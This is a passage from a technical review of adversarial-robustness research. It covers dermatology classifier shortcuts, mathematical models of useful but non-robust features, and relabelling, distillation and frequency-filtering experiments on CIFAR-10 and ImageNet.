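The best algorithms of 2018 and 2019 were more accurate than the average expert at classifying dermatoscopic pictures of pigmented lesions, mostly on light skin and from a fixed list of diseases. Because of the labels, this claim is better supported than any similar claim about ImageNet. But we can't tell from the scores which patterns the algorithms used, and the three clues we have support different conclusions.

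People come closer to a network's accuracy when they combine their opinions. Tschandl and Rinner trained a network that would have ranked in the top quarter of the contest's algorithms. On 600 images, the network was right 76.9% of the time and single readers were right 64.8% of the time. Groups of readers who pooled their answers reached 73.7%, which closes about three quarters of the gap. Much of the individual readers' deficit against this network therefore came from inconsistent use of evidence that people can see. Combining the groups' answers with the network's gave 81.0%, so each was right on some images that the other got wrong. The best contest entries were more accurate than this network, and pooling might not have brought people as close to them.

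Readers in the 2018 contest often missed actinic keratosis, which was one reason the machines did better. Tschandl and Rinner made heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to their network's answers. For this diagnosis, the network gave unusual weight to the skin around the lesion. Sunlight causes actinic keratosis, so the surrounding skin is always sun-damaged. Tschandl and Rinner suspected that doctors overlook this damage because they concentrate on the lesion itself.

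They tested the idea on 189 medical students who had just heard an introductory lecture on dermatoscopy. The students recognised 32.5% of the actinic keratoses before learning about sun damage and 47.3% afterwards. Their accuracy over all seven diagnoses also rose, from 55.2% to 59.1%, which suggests that they were not just naming actinic keratosis more often. This pattern is visible, has a known connection with the disease, and can be learned in minutes. The network's advantage here seems to have come from using parts of the image that doctors did not look at.

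The last clue suggests that the algorithms may have used a shortcut. Some of the Vienna images came from MoleMax, a camera system the hospital uses to monitor patients with many moles, so a MoleMax picture usually shows a harmless mole. In the 2019 contest, the 25 best algorithms correctly classified 99% of the moles photographed with this system and none of the melanomas. Combalia and colleagues attribute this to the different mix of moles and melanomas in each source. The algorithms probably recognised the look of MoleMax pictures and classified them as moles. There may have been very few MoleMax melanomas, so this is a suspicion more than a finding. If it is correct, the shortcut would have raised the algorithms' scores on every test that included MoleMax pictures.

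A biopsy can confirm a network's answer but doesn't show what in the picture led to it. To find that out, researchers have to alter the pictures, for example by hiding the lesion or by adding or removing the ink marks surgeons draw beside it, and see whether the answer changes.

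## Mathematical models of patterns that predict a class but cannot be seen

In a mathematical model, the modeller decides how the images of each class differ, and so has a full list of the patterns that separate the classes. Nobody has such a list for photographs of skin. The modeller can use the list to calculate what a classifier will learn and how a perturbation will affect it, but real photographs may not resemble the model.

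### Definitions of useful and robust

Ilyas and colleagues define useful and robust features mathematically for two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. Each image x and its label are drawn together at random from a distribution D, which represents all the images the classifier might be given. A feature f turns an image into one number. Ilyas and colleagues shift and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1 over D, because otherwise multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as useful.

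A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ greater than 0, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

E stands for the average over D. The product y · f(x) is positive when the feature has the same sign as the label, so the average measures how well the feature tracks the label. When the classes are equally common, this average is the ordinary correlation coefficient.

A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ greater than 0, if

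E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ, with the infimum taken over all δ in Δ(x)

Here δ is a perturbation and Δ(x) is the set of perturbations within the limit. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value a permitted perturbation can give the product, so the formula averages the worst case for each image.

A feature is useful but non-robust if it meets the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second even for γ = 0, so the worst perturbations make the average negative.

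### Ten thousand faint pixels

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a model with an easily calculated feature that predicts an image's class but that people cannot see. For example, an image could have 10,000 pixels, each with independent random noise of standard deviation 1. The noise would have a mean of +0.03 in class +1 and −0.03 in class −1. Images of either class would look like static to a person.

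Guessing the class from the sign of a single pixel is right only 51.2% of the time. Averaging 10,000 independent pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.01 and leaves the mean at 0.03 on the correct side of zero. The mean is then three standard deviations from zero, so the sign of the average is right 99.87% of the time.

A perturbation can move every pixel by 0.06 against the label, which is 6% of the noise already there. In class +1, this lowers the mean from +0.03 to −0.03, and the average then gives the right class only 0.13% of the time. If each pixel moved by 0.06 in a random direction instead, the changes would mostly cancel and accuracy would hardly fall. Szegedy and colleagues found the same contrast between computed perturbations and random noise.

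After the computed shift, an image from class +1 has independent pixels with a mean of −0.03 and a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary images from class −1 have the same distribution, so no classifier, human or machine, could tell the two apart, however many examples it had seen. The perturbation is the difference between the class means, so in this model it carries information about the target class. If the shifted images were relabelled as class −1 and used for training, nothing in their pixels would show that the labels were wrong.

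Tsipras and colleagues also gave each image one strong feature, which is either +1 or −1 and matches the label in, say, 95% of images. A shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign.

| Feature | Correlation with label | After the worst shift of 0.06 | Accuracy | After the worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One faint pixel | 0.03 | −0.03 | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| Average of 10,000 faint pixels | 0.95 | −0.95 | 99.87% | 0.13% |
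| Strong feature | 0.90 | 0.84 | 95% | 95% |

A classifier that uses only the strong feature is robust but can't exceed 95% accuracy. To do better, it has to use the faint pixels, which makes it vulnerable. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with at least 99% accuracy on ordinary images classifies at most 19% of perturbed ones correctly. A perturbed image from class +1 usually has a strong feature of +1 and faint pixels typical of class −1. The same combination appears in the 5% of ordinary class −1 images whose strong feature is wrong. A classifier with 99% accuracy must assign most of those images to class −1, so it must also assign most of the perturbed images with this combination to class −1.

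Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may beat people on some benchmarks partly by using brittle features that people ignore. In the model, a person who noticed only the strong feature would stay at 95% accuracy, while a network could pass 99% by adding up many weak features that look like noise.

### Distance in the data and distance in pixels

Ilyas and colleagues extended this model to measurements that vary by different amounts and can depend on one another. Images of class y follow a Gaussian distribution with mean y · μ and covariance Σ, which describes how widely images of one class spread in each direction. The most accurate classifier predicts the class of an image x from the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Multiplying by the inverse of the covariance gives a lot of weight to directions in which images of the same class hardly vary.

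Suppose an image consists of only two independent measurements. One is bold, with means of +2 and −2 in the two classes and a standard deviation of 1. The other is faint, with means of +0.3 and −0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The best classifier gives the faint measurement 15 times as much weight per unit of change as the bold one.

Moving the faint measurement by 0.6 is a small step in pixel distance, which the limit on perturbations restricts. But it is six standard deviations, enough to take the measurement from one class's mean to the other's. Statisticians call distance measured in standard deviations Mahalanobis distance. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in their model, vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the two distances. For a given total variance, perturbations do the least damage when images vary equally in all directions.

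They also worked out what adversarial training changes. For small limits, the classifier still learns the true means, but it replaces the true covariance with

½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( Σ/λ + ¼Σ² )

I is the identity matrix, which represents equal variance in every direction. The number 1/λ is zero if no perturbation is permitted and grows as the limit on perturbations increases. If it is 0.1 in the example, the assumed variance of the faint measurement rises from 0.01 to 0.14, and that of the bold one from 1 to 1.19. The classifier therefore treats the faint measurement as much less reliable than it is, and gives it 1.3 times the weight of the bold one instead of 15 times. Its accuracy falls from 99.98% to 99.1%, but an average image must now shift by 1.46 instead of 0.43 to reach the boundary between the classes.

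Adversarial training also moves the most effective direction for a perturbation closer to the line joining the two class means, from 78° away for the ordinary classifier to 44° away. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why the directions computed from adversarially trained networks make more sense to people.

A classifier can sometimes be robust without losing accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a similar model in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training finds one that is accurate but fragile. So a network's use of non-robust features doesn't prove that accuracy required them.

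### Two objections to the definition

Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, looked for such features in CIFAR-10 photographs of trucks and frogs. He considered only linear features, which are weighted sums of pixel values. For these, the correlation that remains under attack has a simple formula:

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖⁎ / ‖a‖_Σ

The first term is the feature's usefulness, and ε is the limit on the perturbation. Here a is the list of pixel weights, ‖a‖⁎ is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the weighted sum, and ‖a‖_Σ is the sum's normal spread over the images. For the average of 10,000 pixels, the formula gives 0.95 − 0.06 × 1/0.0316, or −0.95, as in the table.

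Goh started with the main directions in which the photographs vary. The fine-grained patterns among them were both less useful and less robust than the coarse ones, and no single direction was clearly useful and non-robust. He then built useful, non-robust features in two ways, one of which was to add up all the non-robust directions, giving each the sign that agreed with the label. The faint pixels work this way, and it is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

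The other was to mix a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, one could take the strong feature from the model above and add faint noise unrelated to the class, magnified a thousand times so that it varies as much as the strong feature. The sum still correlates with the label, at about 0.64, because it contains the strong feature, but a tiny change to the noise can reverse the sum. By the definition, the sum is a useful, non-robust feature, although the noise contains no class information.

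Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that their framework permits such mixtures, but argue that mixtures cannot explain the results of their retraining experiments. A perturbation aimed at the mixture would change only the useless noise. A new network trained on the relabelled images would then link the strong feature to the wrong class and do badly on ordinary images, which did not happen. The experiments therefore test something narrower than the definition describes. Like Goh, Ilyas and colleagues regard finding a definition that excludes the mixtures as an open problem.

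Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition "vacuous". He argues that it makes every distribution of images have non-robust features, because for any robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same value on every image in the distribution. Suppose one feature measures furriness, and a second equals furriness on every image that can actually occur and minus furriness on every other image. The two have the same correlation with the label, but a small perturbation can reverse the second feature if it produces an image that would never occur naturally. The second feature is non-robust only because of how it was defined outside the data.

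This objection seems right about the formulas. They allow any function to count as a feature, so we can't learn anything about a set of photographs from the mere existence of useful, non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues did not address this point in their published reply to Nakkiran. But the 10,000-pixel example doesn't depend on such a trick, because its feature is a plain average and the perturbed images do occur. The definition needs to restrict which functions count as features, and part of Nakkiran's complaint is that the answer depends on that choice.

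### Features from a kernel

One way to restrict the choice is to let the training images and the network's design determine the list of features. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (Tsilivis and Kempe, 2022) does this with a kernel, a formula that scores how similar two images are. If a network is extremely wide and training changes its parameters only slightly, its output for a new image is a weighted sum of the training images' labels. The weights depend on similarity scores given by the neural tangent kernel, which the network's design fixes before training begins.

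Tsilivis and Kempe put the scores for all pairs of n training images into a table and split the table into n separate patterns, its eigenvectors. Each eigenvector v has a size s, its eigenvalue, and yields one feature:

f(x) = (1/s) · (k(x)ᵀv) · (vᵀY)

Here k(x) lists the similarity of the image x to every training image, and Y lists the training labels. The n features sum exactly to the network's output, which rules out a function invented to behave oddly outside the data.

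Tsilivis and Kempe then tested the features on CIFAR-10 photographs of cars and planes. They measured usefulness as a feature's accuracy on new photographs, and robustness as its accuracy after a perturbation computed against that feature. Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust, and some made sense to people. One seemed to respond to a picture's dominant colour and another to horizontal edges. But many of the first 100 features predicted the class and failed under perturbation. Tsilivis and Kempe write that these seem random to human observers, a judgement they apparently made by looking at the features.

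This is better evidence about photographs than the Gaussian models provide, because the features came from real pictures and predicted the labels of new ones. Perturbations computed from the kernel, without access to a trained network's weights, also reduced the accuracy of wide trained networks to 0%. In this setting, the vulnerability therefore comes from the data and the network's design rather than from chance in training. However, this evidence applies to networks whose weights barely change during training. In networks trained in the usual way, the similarity scores change during training, and Tsilivis and Kempe showed features only for fairly simple designs. When they kept only the robust features, they could not get a classifier that was both accurate and robust.

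### Learning from perturbations alone

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved that a small network with one layer of hidden units can learn about the classes from perturbations computed from another network. The proof assumes two classes, unlimited training time and training images that are nearly orthogonal, meaning that no two resemble each other pixel by pixel.

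Under these assumptions, an earlier theorem by other researchers implies that the trained network classifies a new image z by the sign of

λ₁y₁⟨x₁, z⟩ + λ₂y₂⟨x₂, z⟩ + … + λ_N y_N⟨x_N, z⟩

The brackets ⟨x₁, z⟩ measure the overlap between the first training image and the new one, y₁ is that training image's label, and the λs are positive weights of similar size. Each training image shifts the result toward its own class in proportion to its overlap with z. The quickest way to change the result is to add a faint copy of λ₁y₁x₁ + … + λ_N y_N x_N to the image, or to subtract it, depending on the target class. The perturbation is therefore a composite of the whole training set, with opposite signs for the two classes. It looks like noise because so many images are superimposed in it.

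Kumano and colleagues then derive how a second network behaves after training on the perturbed images with their target labels. Its decision is the sum of two terms, one from the visible images with their wrong labels and one from the perturbations. The second term has the same sign as the first network's decision. If the target labels are random, the contributions of the visible images largely cancel out as the number of images grows, and the second term outweighs the first. The two networks then agree on almost any new image, except those that strongly resemble a few training images and have little in common with the rest.

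The result also holds, under further conditions on size, when the perturbations are added to pure noise instead of photographs. Kumano and colleagues checked this with artificial images of 10,000 values each. A network trained on 10,000 perturbed noise images classified the original training images with 99% accuracy, although none of them were in its own training set. A network trained on noise without perturbations stayed at 50%. The method worked less well on real datasets. A network trained on perturbed noise reached at most 33% on handwritten digits and 30% on small pictures of clothing, where chance is 10%. On CIFAR-10 it stayed at chance, possibly because noise is too unlike photographs.

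The assumption of near-orthogonality is extreme. If all the images have the same overall magnitude, the cosine of the angle between any two must be below 1/(3N), where N is the number of training images. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, that is 1/150,000. Two images of random static the size of CIFAR-10 images (3,072 values each) typically have a cosine near 1/55, and photographs share far more structure than static. The theorem also covers only perturbations much smaller than those commonly used.

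*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) removes both restrictions, allowing any data and any size of perturbation, but requires a very wide network. The necessary width grows with the square of the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, that square is over nine million before other factors are included, though about 100 hidden units were enough in the paper's tests on Gaussian data. The perturbation is again a weighted sum of the training images, plus a bounded remainder.

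The theorem covers "any data," but it guarantees that the two networks agree on a given image only when the formulas approximating their outputs have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. Larger perturbations and more training images help move the second network's formula away from zero. The theorem does not establish whether most photographs meet all these conditions.

These theorems also do not establish the claim about class information. They show that a perturbation can pass on what the first network learned from its training set, whether or not that has anything to do with a real class. In the artificial experiment that reached 99%, the original "images" were random static and their labels were assigned by coin toss, so there were no classes to learn. The second network recovered arbitrary labels for particular images, which would not help predict the label of a new one. A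 composite of the training set is informative about new images only if the training labels follow a pattern that new images share, as they do in the 10,000-pixel model.

### From the models to photographs

In these models, a pattern too faint to see can predict a class almost perfectly, and a small perturbation can consist of exactly that pattern. The models don't show that photographs contain such patterns, or that perturbations computed against real networks consist of them.

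Accuracy in the 10,000-pixel example depends heavily on the noise being independent from pixel to pixel. If every pair of pixels had a correlation of 0.01, perhaps because some pictures are slightly brighter overall, the average would be right only 62% of the time, and no other use of the pixels would do better. But if the classes differed by a fixed mixture of lighter and darker pixels instead of an even brightening, a classifier could subtract the shared brightness and recover almost all the lost accuracy. The amount of invisible information in a photograph therefore depends on details of its structure that the model leaves out.

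Gaussian models can also be misleading about training. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that a classifier can reach perfect accuracy on new data from two Gaussian classes even after an arbitrarily strong adversary has perturbed its training data, leaving nearly all of it effectively mislabelled. The paper notes that this does not happen with CIFAR-10 and warns against assuming that results from simple data will generalize.

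A different model can predict the same retraining result without any class information in the perturbations. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) proposes that ordinary images lie on a thin sheet within the space of all possible pixel values. The network's boundary runs very close to this sheet, dipping just below the cats and rising just above the bowls of guacamole. A perturbation pushes a cat down through the boundary. Ordinary images hardly vary in that direction, so it has little to do with being a cat. A second network trained on the displaced images, with their target labels, must have a boundary close to them. The original cats end up on the cat side of that boundary, so the second network classifies them correctly. Both this model and that of Ilyas and colleagues can account for a network that learns from relabelled images, so choosing between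 them requires experiments on real photographs.

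## Training a network on images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind. They wanted to find out whether a perturbation that makes a network classify a photograph as a cat contains real information about cats. They trained a new network only on perturbed photographs, nearly all labelled with the wrong class, and then tested whether it could recognise cats in ordinary photographs.

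### From "dog" to "cat"

They used two collections. One was CIFAR-10. The other was Restricted ImageNet, which merges 203 of ImageNet's classes into nine broad ones, including dog, cat, bird and insect. A photograph of a dog from Restricted ImageNet goes through the experiment like this:

1. Ilyas and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, on the original photographs with their correct labels. It classifies the photograph as "dog".
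2. They choose "cat" as the target class. A program uses the network's weights to compute a perturbation towards "cat" in 100 small steps. The network now classifies the altered photograph as "cat", while a person still sees the same dog.
3. They file the altered photograph under "cat". They treat every other training photograph in the same way, each with its own target class, and so obtain a relabelled training set.
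4. They train a fresh network on the relabelled set alone.
5. They test the fresh network on unaltered photographs that were in neither training set, and score it against the correct labels.

Ilyas and colleagues limited the perturbation's total length across the image instead of the change to each pixel value. To calculate this length, they put pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, squared all the changes, added them up and took the square root. The length could be at most 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 image. If a perturbation of that length were spread evenly over the image's 3,072 values, each would change by about 2.3 on a scale from 0 to 255.

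The researchers chose the target classes in two ways. In one version, each photograph got a random target, which could be its own class, so about one in nine kept its correct label (one in ten on CIFAR-10). In the other, a fixed rule gave each class the label of the next one on the list. All dogs were labelled "cat", all cats "frog", and so on until the insects, which were labelled "dog".

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
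|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The networks trained on relabelled images did much better. A person who studied the same images and labels would have learned nothing useful, or under the fixed rule would have learned the wrong names, such as "cat" for a dog.

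The 64.4% accuracy on Restricted ImageNet is hard to interpret because the dataset's classes are very unequal in size. Of the 203 ImageNet classes merged to make it, 118 are dogs. If the test photographs follow the same proportions, answering "dog" every time would score 58%. But the fixed-target training set wouldn't teach a network to do that, because only about a tenth of its images are labelled "dog", and those are all insects. More than half are dogs labelled "cat", so a network that had learned only how common each label was would always answer "cat" and be right about 2% of the time. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is easier to interpret because its classes are equally common.

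### Two ways to fit the labels

Under the fixed rule, a network can fit the label "cat" in two ways. It can learn to apply the label to pictures that look like dogs, or to pictures with a certain faint pattern added by the perturbations. Both ways work on the training set. Given an untouched photograph of a dog, a network that relies on appearance will answer "cat", while one that relies on the faint patterns will answer "dog", provided that photographs of real dogs contain the pattern that the perturbations added to the insect pictures.

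The fixed rule is the stricter test because the visible evidence always points to the wrong class, so a network that relied on it would get nearly every test photograph wrong. With random targets, dogs appear equally often under every label, so looking like a dog doesn't help predict the label, but it doesn't mislead the network either. The network might still use some slight visible hint that the perturbation added.

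Ilyas and colleagues tested the fixed-target network on CIFAR-10 to see which rule it had learned. It gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class on the list, the answer it would give if it went by looks, for 16.2%. The remaining 40% of its answers fit neither rule. So the visible evidence had some influence on the network, but the faint patterns had more.

A control experiment reversed this result. Ilyas and colleagues computed the perturbations from an adversarially trained network, whose answers rarely change when an image is slightly perturbed. The training images were again slightly perturbed and mislabelled, but the perturbations should now have added few non-robust features. With fixed targets, the new network gave the correct class for only 5.8% of the CIFAR-10 test images and the next class on the list for 65.5%, because it had learned to match the wrong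 labels to how the images looked. Mislabelled images therefore teach a network the correct classes only if the perturbations come from a network that uses non-robust features.

*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the same team's replies to their critics, explains what they take this result to mean. Suppose the original network associated "cat" with a pattern that is no more common in photographs of cats than in other photographs. A program computing perturbations towards "cat" would add that pattern to the photographs of dogs, and the fresh network would learn to associate it with "cat". This would not help the fresh network classify ordinary photographs, where the pattern is unrelated to the class, so its test accuracy would be poor. Since its accuracy was well above chance, the team concludes that at least some of the added patterns are useful for classifying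 ordinary images.

Ilyas and colleagues chose the training settings by trying many combinations, which might also have inflated the scores. To check, they tested the CIFAR-10 networks on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of images that other researchers had gathered in a similar way. The fixed-target network scored 44% there, about the same as before, and the random-target network scored 55%.

### Images rebuilt from a network's features

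If non-robust features make networks vulnerable, removing those features from the training images should make a network less vulnerable, even with ordinary training. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with a companion dataset they called "robustified".

Ilyas and colleagues started with an adversarially trained network. Just before giving its answer, such a network reduces an image to a list of numbers, which alone determine the answer. They treated these numbers as the network's features. To rebuild a photograph of a dog, they took another training image at random, for example a ship, and adjusted its pixels in 1,000 steps until the network computed nearly the same numbers for it as for the dog. They labelled the result "dog". The rebuilt image has the dog features that the robust network uses. Any other features should come from the ship, and because the starting images were chosen at random,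 those features should not help to predict the label.

They then trained an ordinary network on the rebuilt images. As a control, they also rebuilt the images using an ordinary network's features. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, first unaltered and then after perturbations of two lengths.

| Training set and method | Unaltered | Length 0.25 | Length 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
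| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the robustified images withstood about half of the smaller perturbations, while one trained the same way on the original images withstood almost none. Vulnerability therefore depends partly on what the training images contain. The robustified images did not transfer all of the first network's robustness, partly because ordinary test images differ from rebuilt ones. On rebuilt test images, accuracy under the smaller perturbations was 62.5%.

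The control is also relevant to invisible patterns, because images rebuilt from an ordinary network's features mostly still looked like the images they started from. A person would see, for example, a ship labelled "dog". Yet a network trained on these images reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for one trained on perturbed images with random targets. The difference is likely because the rebuilding did not limit the total change to an image, and because matching a whole list of feature values probably passes on more information than pushing a network towards a single class.

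### Transfer and what a network can learn

Ilyas and colleagues also looked for evidence that perturbations transfer because networks share non-robust features, and not just the same faults.

Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images, which they had perturbed using a ResNet-50 network. Some designs learned much more from these images than others, as measured by accuracy on ordinary test images. The researchers then trained the same designs in the ordinary way and tested how often ResNet-50's perturbations caused them to make errors. The designs that had learned the most from the perturbed images were also the most susceptible to the perturbations. The pattern was the same when the researchers counted a perturbation as successful only if it produced its target class.

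Five designs is a small sample, and designs that resemble ResNet-50 might share both its faults and its useful features. But transfer was correlated with accuracy on ordinary photographs, which a shared fault would not improve. Nakkiran provided a sixth case by constructing perturbations that do not transfer, and new networks could not learn the classes from them. Engstrom and colleagues say this case fits the same trend line.

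### Faint visible evidence

Gabriel Goh, then at OpenAI, measured a weakness in the random-target experiment. A perturbation might slightly strengthen features that people can see. If so, the new network could learn from these faint robust features, and its accuracy would not show that non-robust features are informative.

Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a single robust feature that equals +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Suppose a perturbation can move it by 0.1. The table shows the feature's value after a perturbation towards the new label.

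| | Filed under "cat" | Filed under "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a cat | +1.1 | +0.9 |
| Photograph of a dog | −0.9 | −1.1 |

With random targets, all four combinations of animal and label are equally common, so the feature averages +0.1 for images labelled "cat" and −0.1 for those labelled "dog". This hint is weak but points to the correct class, and a network could learn from it. Under the fixed rule, every dog is labelled "cat" and every cat is labelled "dog", so the averages become −0.9 and +0.9. The feature then points strongly to the wrong class, and a leak of this size could not reverse that.

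*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) tested how much robust features leak into the relabelled images in practice. Goh trained a linear classifier on CIFAR-10 to be robust and took its ten weighted sums of pixels as features, after confirming by calculation that they were robust to perturbations of length 0.25. This standard was fairly lenient, because the perturbations in the relabelled images could be twice as long. He then trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only these ten features, and tested it on ordinary images.

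With random targets, Goh's linear classifier scored 23.5%. He concluded that robust features account for at least 23.5 points of the original result. He compared this with a total of 88%, which is the figure for Restricted ImageNet, but he ran his test on CIFAR-10, where the total was 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so he showed that robust features account for at least 13.5 of the roughly 53 points above chance. He called his figure a weak lower bound because a deep network might pick up robust features that a linear classifier cannot.

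With fixed targets, Goh's classifier scored 6.81%, which is below chance. The robust features misled it, as intended. He found no evidence of a leak there and considered it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the fixed-target accuracy. Engstrom and colleagues replied that his concern was valid and had been one of their reasons for creating the fixed-target set.

The control with the adversarially trained network supports Goh's estimate. Perturbations computed from that network should mainly change robust features, and a new network trained on images with these perturbations scored 25.2% with random targets, close to his 23.5%. The 63.3% and 87.9% scores therefore probably somewhat overstate the invisible information. The fixed-target scores are more likely to be too low, because relying on the visible evidence would lead the network to wrong answers.

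### Learning from another network's mistakes

Eric Wallace, then at the University of California, Berkeley, raised a deeper objection in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), which showed that a network can learn from unperturbed images with wrong labels.

He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the training images, which gave it a mediocre 63.1% accuracy on the test images. He then had it classify all 50,000 training images, discarded those it got right, and kept the other 18,768 with the network's wrong answers as their labels. A new network trained only on these mistakes classified 49.7% of the ordinary test images correctly. This was higher than the fixed-target network's accuracy, even though the new network's training images had no perturbations.

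Wallace explains both results as distillation, the practice of training one network to imitate another. The wrong labels come from a trained network, so they contain information about how that network classifies images. A new network that learns to reproduce the labels partly recovers the old network's behaviour, including its correct answers.

In one of two more extreme experiments, Wallace scattered 32 points at random in a square and randomly gave each one of two labels. He trained a small network until it had memorised all 32, perturbed the points until the network changed its answers, and trained a second network on the perturbed points with those wrong answers as labels. The second network gave the original label for 23 of the 32 original points, when guessing would give about 16. Because the original labels were random, there was no real class to learn. The second network had learned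 part of the first network's boundary between the two labels.

The other experiment used a network that recognised handwritten digits with 99.1% accuracy. Wallace showed it pictures of clothing and labelled each one with the digit it predicted, so a dress might be labelled "8". A new network trained only on the clothing pictures and these labels recognised 91.04% of real handwritten digits. When he adjusted the clothing pictures to have the same average brightness and contrast as the digits, accuracy rose to 94.5%.

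Engstrom and colleagues answered that the distillation explanation, properly understood, is the same as their own hypothesis. Their results held when the new network had a different design from the old one, so the new network could not have been recovering the old one's weights. It could recover the old network's features, but those would help on ordinary images only if they really predicted the classes. They suggested that the same thing happened in Wallace's experiment. His mediocre network might have associated green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labelled a horse in a field as a frog. A new network trained on that mistake would learn that green suggests "frog", which is useful for classifying real photographs of frogs.

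They also doubted that just any large collection of a network's answers is enough to reconstruct it. A linear classifier has so few adjustable numbers that a modest set of its answers determines them, but a deep network can fit a whole training set in many different ways. Nakkiran's images also have labels that agree with the original network's answers, as the fixed-target images do, yet a new network trained on them learns nothing about the classes. If that agreement were enough, the new network should have learned the classes from Nakkiran's images too.

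This reply is right about one thing. The original network learned from correctly labelled photographs, and neither network had trained on the test photographs. A new network that does well on the test must have received some information about the real classes, even if it came through the original network. Wallace's 32 points do not contradict this, because he tested the second network on the same points that the first had memorised.

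But the horse in the field also shows that mislabelling proves little by itself, because people can see a green background. Networks tend to make mistakes on images that resemble the wrong class in some way, so Wallace's labels were probably often wrong for understandable reasons, and his 49.7% is not evidence of patterns people cannot see. The fixed-target experiment is different because its visible evidence is systematically misleading.

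The reply to the objection does not settle whether each perturbed dog contains some of what distinguishes cats, even though the relabelled set as a whole passes on class information. A new network could instead learn from the set where the old one drew the boundaries between classes, as happened with the perturbed points in the square. The dimpled manifold model describes how this could happen with photographs. Nakkiran's images count against the simplest version of this idea, since they too lie on the wrong side of the old network's boundaries, but they do not rule the idea out, because he designed his perturbations not to transfer.

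### Photographs with most of their content removed

One way around the problem is to test without perturbations. If a network can classify photographs stripped of everything people recognise, the class information it uses must have been in the photographs.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from broad, low-frequency ones that set the colour of large areas to fine, high-frequency ones that change from one pixel to the next. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) filtered out all but the highest frequencies from ImageNet photographs, which left pictures in which people can see almost nothing. Networks trained and tested on these pictures reached about 50% accuracy. Guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time, and the same network design scored 76.2% on unfiltered photographs.

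The filter is the same for every image and uses no information about the classes, so it cannot pass on any network's answers. The result therefore shows more directly than the relabelling experiments that photographs contain class information which people do not normally see. It doesn't show that the information would be meaningless to people if they could see it. Yin and colleagues had to amplify the filtered pictures to print them. Fine detail usually includes the outlines of objects, so the amplified pictures might be quite recognisable, but Yin and colleagues don't report testing this on people.

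They also did the opposite and kept only the lowest frequencies, until the photographs looked like simple blobs of colour. Networks still classified more than 30% correctly. People can see these blobs, but would find it hard to tell which of 1,000 things a particular arrangement represents.

Yin and colleagues thought the high-frequency patterns were probably related to the features in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues. The overlap can only be partial, because Yin's group found that perturbations computed against an ordinary network are spread over all frequencies, though they contain more high-frequency detail than natural images do. Their ordinary network was also sensitive to added patterns at every frequency except the very lowest. This explains why attempts to protect networks by filtering out fine detail, for example with JPEG compression, have failed.

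Carter and colleagues removed pixels instead of frequencies. They extended their test of 5% fragments from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. There, a network trained on 10% of the pixels scored 71.4%, while a network of the same design that used whole photographs scored 77.5%. The pixels that mattered most to the first network often lay outside the object. In a photograph of a giant panda they included bamboo, and in one of a pizza they lay along the plate and the table.

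Here too, the selection of pixels may have revealed the predictions of the network that chose them. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of such a selection can reveal the class even without the pixels' colours. If the removed pixels all get the same fixed value, as they did here, a new network can detect exactly where they were. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes the same problem and proposes filling the gaps with noisy estimates based on the remaining pixels, so that the shape is hard to detect.

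Carter and colleagues' own results suggest that the selection of pixels revealed a good deal about the selecting network's answers. A small network, ResNet20, scored 92.5% when they trained it on whole CIFAR-10 images. The same design scored 94.9% when they trained it on fragments, each a twentieth of an image, chosen by ResNet18, a larger and more accurate network. A fragment cannot contain more information about an image's class than the whole image does, so the small network probably did better because ResNet18's choice of pixels revealed ResNet18's answers. When ResNet18 was instead trained on fragments chosen by ResNet20, its score fell from 95.2% to 92.5%, the same as ResNet20's score on whole images.

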